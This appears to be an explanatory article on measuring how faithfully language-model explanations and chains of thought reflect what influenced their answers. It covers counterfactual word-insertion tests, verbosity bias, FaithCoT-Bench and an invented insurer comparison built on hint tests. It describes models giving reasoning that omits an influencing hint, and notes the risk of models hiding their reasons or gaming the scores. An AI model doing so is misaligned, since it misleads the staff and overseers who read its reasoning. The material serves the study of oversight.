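*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model reads that four horses are pulling a carriage and has to decide whether it follows that the horses are scrawny. It answers that they may or may not be. When the researchers insert the word "joyous" before "horses", the model decides that the horses aren't scrawny and explains that this is because they are joyous. The reasoning is odd, but the explanation passes the faithfulness test because it mentions the word that changed the answer.

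A model can pass the test every time by repeating the entire question as its explanation, since this mentions every influential word, but the reader learns nothing about which words mattered. The test also doesn't measure how far the probabilities move. A shift from 49% to 51% can count because it changes the answer, while a shift from 1% to 49% may not.

Siegel and colleagues correct both problems by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than others. They measure a word's impact by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible answers:

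$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities of answer $x$ before and after the insertion. If $M_i$ is 1 when the explanation mentions inserted word $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score is the correlation between impact and mention:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}.$$

CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test, and the bars mark averages. Suppose four inserted words have impacts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. A model gets a score of 0.97 if it mentions only the first two words, and 0.16 if it mentions only the first and third. If it mentions all four, $M$ never varies, so the correlation is undefined and the model gets no credit.

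The correction changed which explanations looked best. Llama 2 70B left out the influential word in 24.1% of cases on commonsense questions and 29.3% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so the original test favours the commonsense explanations. But their CCT score was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 for the sentence-pair explanations. The commonsense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words at similar rates.

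### Length, scale and instruction tuning

The correlation has a bias of its own, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, identified in a study of 75 models. Most inserted words don't change the answer, so even a modest habit of mentioning irrelevant words produces many false alarms and lowers the correlation. Let TPR be the share of influential words that the explanations mention, FPR the share of other words that they mention, and $k$ the number of influential words divided by the number of others. If impact is simply whether the answer changed, the correlation is

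$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR}+\text{FPR})\,\bigl(k(1-\text{TPR})+1-\text{FPR}\bigr)}}.$$

The next table applies this to two invented styles of explanation. The 1.4% comes from the study, where that share of insertions changed the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on one dataset.

| Style | TPR | FPR | Correlation if 1.4% of words matter | Correlation if 50% matter |
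|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Long | 90% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Which style scores better depends on the words the researchers happened to insert. The short style does better when few of those words are influential, and the long style does better when many are, even though neither style has changed.

Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each instruction-tuned model for explanations of several lengths and plot TPR against FPR. Their score, F-AUROC, is the area under the outer edge of these points. It runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information about which words mattered, to 1. A model that could write in both styles in the table would get credit for both and score 0.84. The share of influential words wouldn't affect the score.

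Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. Plots for the Qwen 2.5 family show that larger models could mention more influential words without mentioning more irrelevant ones. Instruction tuning mostly made explanations longer or shorter, so models mentioned more of both kinds of word or fewer of both.

These results and those of the early-answering studies, in which larger models often looked less faithful, can both be right because the two tests measure different properties. Unlike early answering, the counterfactual test doesn't penalise a model for being able to answer without its explanation.

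The tasks may still account for part of the improvement with model size. On commonsense questions, a capable model usually decides for the reasons a person would expect, so a plausible explanation will tend to be faithful too. Siegel and colleagues make this point and warn that the result may not hold when a model has a reason to hide how it decided. They also warn against training on these scores, since a model could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. Their software only checks whether the inserted word appears, so an explanation that calls the word irrelevant would still count as mentioning it.

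### Right answers with unfaithful reasoning

Averages can also hide whether the faithful reasoning led to right or wrong answers. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports both faithfulness and correctness for each chain of thought. The chains come from four models answering questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions.

Two experts labelled them in three rounds. They first worked independently, then discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't agree on. They looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and arguments that consider only the chosen option. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but they had discussed the cases by then.

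| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 790 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 393 |
| Total | 794 | 389 | 1,183 |

The two averages are nearly equal, with 66.8% of answers right and 67.1% of chains faithful, but they don't show how often wrong answers have faithful reasoning. In the table, 189 of the 393 wrong answers (48%) do. The averages would be the same if only 4 did, in which case reading the reasoning would almost never show where a mistake came from, or if all 393 did, in which case it always could. The table also shows 185 right answers with unfaithful reasoning, which count as complete successes when only accuracy is scored.

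Angdembay and colleagues found 120 more chains in the released data than the table above shows, but only 107 right answers with unfaithful reasoning. In their count, 69% of the unfaithful chains have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the table, so the strength of the link between accuracy and faithfulness depends on the version of the data.

Some labels are also debatable. One model explained that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concluded that the word never stood for a longer phrase. The annotators marked this as an unexplained reversal, though the conclusion seems to follow from the explanation. Counting skipped steps as unfaithful is also a problem, because a capable model may leave out a step that any reader could supply.

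Language-model judges usually matched the annotators' labels better than did tests that alter the reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B on logic questions, the best judge had an F1 score of 77.7 out of 100, compared with 48.6 for the early answering test. This agreement is weaker support for judges than it looks, because the judges and annotators both look for visible signs in the same text.

### One comparison from start to finish

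Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide whether to pay a claim in full, pay part of it, refuse it or investigate it. Staff read the model's reasoning before acting. The insurer is considering a newer model and tests both models on 2,000 past claims whose correct decisions are known. For the hint test, the insurer adds a manager's remark that favours a wrong decision. All the figures are invented.

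| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 45% | 82% |
| Decisions that change without reasoning | 45% | 18% |
| Decisions that switch to match the remark | 500 | 100 |
| Switches where the reasoning gives the remark as a reason | 300 (60%) | 45 (45%) |
| Switches where the reasoning mentions the remark at all | 350 (70%) | 80 (80%) |

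**Specifying the type of faithfulness.** The insurer wants to know whether the model's reasoning includes what influenced the decision. Quoting the insurance policy correctly is a matter of source faithfulness, which needs a separate test with separate scores for reporting the policy and correcting it. Specifying which type is meant takes a meeting, and it prevents the insurer from mistaking a model whose decisions hardly depend on its reasoning for one whose reasoning leaves out what influenced them.

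**Accuracy with and without reasoning.** Removing the reasoning changes far fewer of the new model's decisions than the old model's, but this doesn't by itself show a loss of faithfulness. The models' accuracy with and without reasoning limits the share of changed decisions to between 10% and 26% for the new model and between 35% and 75% for the old one, so the new model had to score lower. The insurer should report both accuracy figures, which the early-answering test already produces. It should also shuffle the order of the options, as Bentham and colleagues did, so that a habit of choosing the same letter isn't mistaken for a settled decision.

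**Each score should be reported with the number of cases behind it.** The new model's 45% rests on 100 switched decisions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%. Getting 500 switches, as the old model did, would take 10,000 claims and five times the computing. The existing counts already show that the remark influenced the old model without being given as a reason in 200 of the 2,000 claims (10%), compared with 55 (2.8%) for the new one. Reporting these counts keeps the insurer from preferring the old model because of its higher score of 60%.

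Two judges are better than one because the ranking of models can depend on a judge's instructions, as it does here. The strict judge, which counts a remark as acknowledged only if the reasoning gives it as a reason, favours the old model. The lenient judge, which accepts any mention, favours the new one. Both judges, though, find less unacknowledged influence in the new model than in the old one, at 2.8% of claims compared with 10% under the strict judge and 1% compared with 7.5% under the lenient judge. At half a cent per case, the second judge costs $3. A person would need about a day to read the 85 cases on which the judges disagree.

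**Using two measures.** The insurer also makes 10,000 small edits to the claims, such as changing the claimant's postcode, and finds that about 200 of them change each model's decision. The old model's explanations mention 60% of the influential details and 30% of the others, while the new model's explanations mention 75% and 20%. The new model's advantage therefore doesn't come from mentioning everything. This is the most expensive step because so few edits change a decision that the insurer has to test many. The second measure keeps the insurer from generalising from one kind of hint, and provides another test if the developer trained the new model to mention hints.

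The insurer can compare the two models at matched accuracy. On the 400 claims hardest for the new model, its accuracy is 80% with reasoning and 45% without, the same as the old model's across all claims. On those 400 claims, the new model changes 44% of its decisions when its reasoning is removed, compared with 45% for the old model across all claims. The overall gap therefore came from how many claims each model can decide without reasoning. The insurer has to pick the hard claims using one set of runs and score them using another, so that claims the model got wrong by chance don't distort the result. This doubles the computation, and the comparison uses only a fifth of the new model's data. For a summarising model, the insurer would match the amount of copying instead of accuracy.

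**Plotting the frontier.** The new model has three settings for how long it reasons, and the figures so far come from the medium one. Testing the other two as well triples the cost of the hint test for this model.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Switches that give the remark as a reason | Claims with unacknowledged influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 10.0% |
| New, short reasoning | 84% | 80 of 180 (44%) | 5.0% |
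| New, medium reasoning | 92% | 45 of 100 (45%) | 2.8% |
| New, long reasoning | 94% | 50 of 130 (38%) | 4.0% |

If the insurer plots accuracy against the usual hint-test score, the old model is on the frontier, and higher accuracy seems to require less faithful reasoning. If it plots accuracy against unacknowledged influence, the medium setting beats the old model on both measures. The insurer then only has to choose between medium and long reasoning. Long reasoning is two points more accurate, but the remark influences 25 more claims in 2,000 without the model giving it as a reason.
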